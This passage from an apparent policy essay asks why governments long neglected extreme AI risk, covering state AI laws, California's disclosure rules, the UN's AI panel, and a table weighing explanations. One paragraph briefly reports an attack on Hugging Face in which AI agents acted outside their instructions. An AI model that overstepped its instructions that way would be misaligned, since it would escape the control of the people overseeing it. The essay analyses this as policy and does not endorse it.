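American states passed one AI law in 2016 and 150 in 2025, but several of the best-known laws deal with chatbots, fake images and discrimination. California came closest to addressing extreme AI risk in September 2025, when it required developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. The World Economic Forum says the AI chapter of its 2026 report covers labour markets, societies and global security. Concern about war or social breakdown can overlap with concern about extreme AI risk, but neither war nor social breakdown requires a machine that escapes human control.

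In August 2025 the UN General Assembly approved an international scientific panel on AI, the UN's first official assessment body on the subject. The panel came almost two years after Bletchley, so it resulted from political interest rather than starting it. Climate change also had leaders' attention in 1988, the year governments created the IPCC. This suggests that such a body may do more to keep an issue on the agenda than to put it there.

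The attack on Hugging Face could have changed the balance, because agents acted outside their instructions. But officials can treat such an attack as a cybersecurity problem, as James Clapper did with AI in 2016. "Superintelligence" in the names of the new agreements is weak evidence of what governments will do under them. The accord's provisions on auditors and internal controls could serve either purpose.

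### The explanations compared

| Explanation for the earlier neglect | What should have moved AI up the agenda | What happened | How well the explanation holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent crises took leaders' time | A calmer period | AI rose during wars and high inflation | Poorly on its own, though crises may cause delay |
| The evidence was too weak | Clearer signs of ability or danger | Attention jumped after ChatGPT, but GPT-3 had changed little | Well, if the evidence had to be visible to politicians |
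| The warnings came from the wrong people | Warnings from people who build AI | Laboratory heads signed the extinction statement six months after ChatGPT's release | Well, but hard to separate from the evidence |
| Voters did not demand action | Strong public pressure | Leaders held summits while AI was still missing from Pew's list of threats | Partly, since leaders acted without clear pressure |
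| Privacy took AI's place | A decline in attention to privacy | AI grew alongside privacy, then got hearings of its own | Poorly |
| Governments attended to other questions about AI | Nothing, for AI in general, but a new reason to consider catastrophe | Strategies and laws multiplied from 2017, and most later debate concerned work, security and growth | Well before 2023, and partly since |
| AI had not yet done serious harm | A serious incident | Leaders met in 2023 without one, and the American response in 2026 was voluntary | Poorly as a full explanation |
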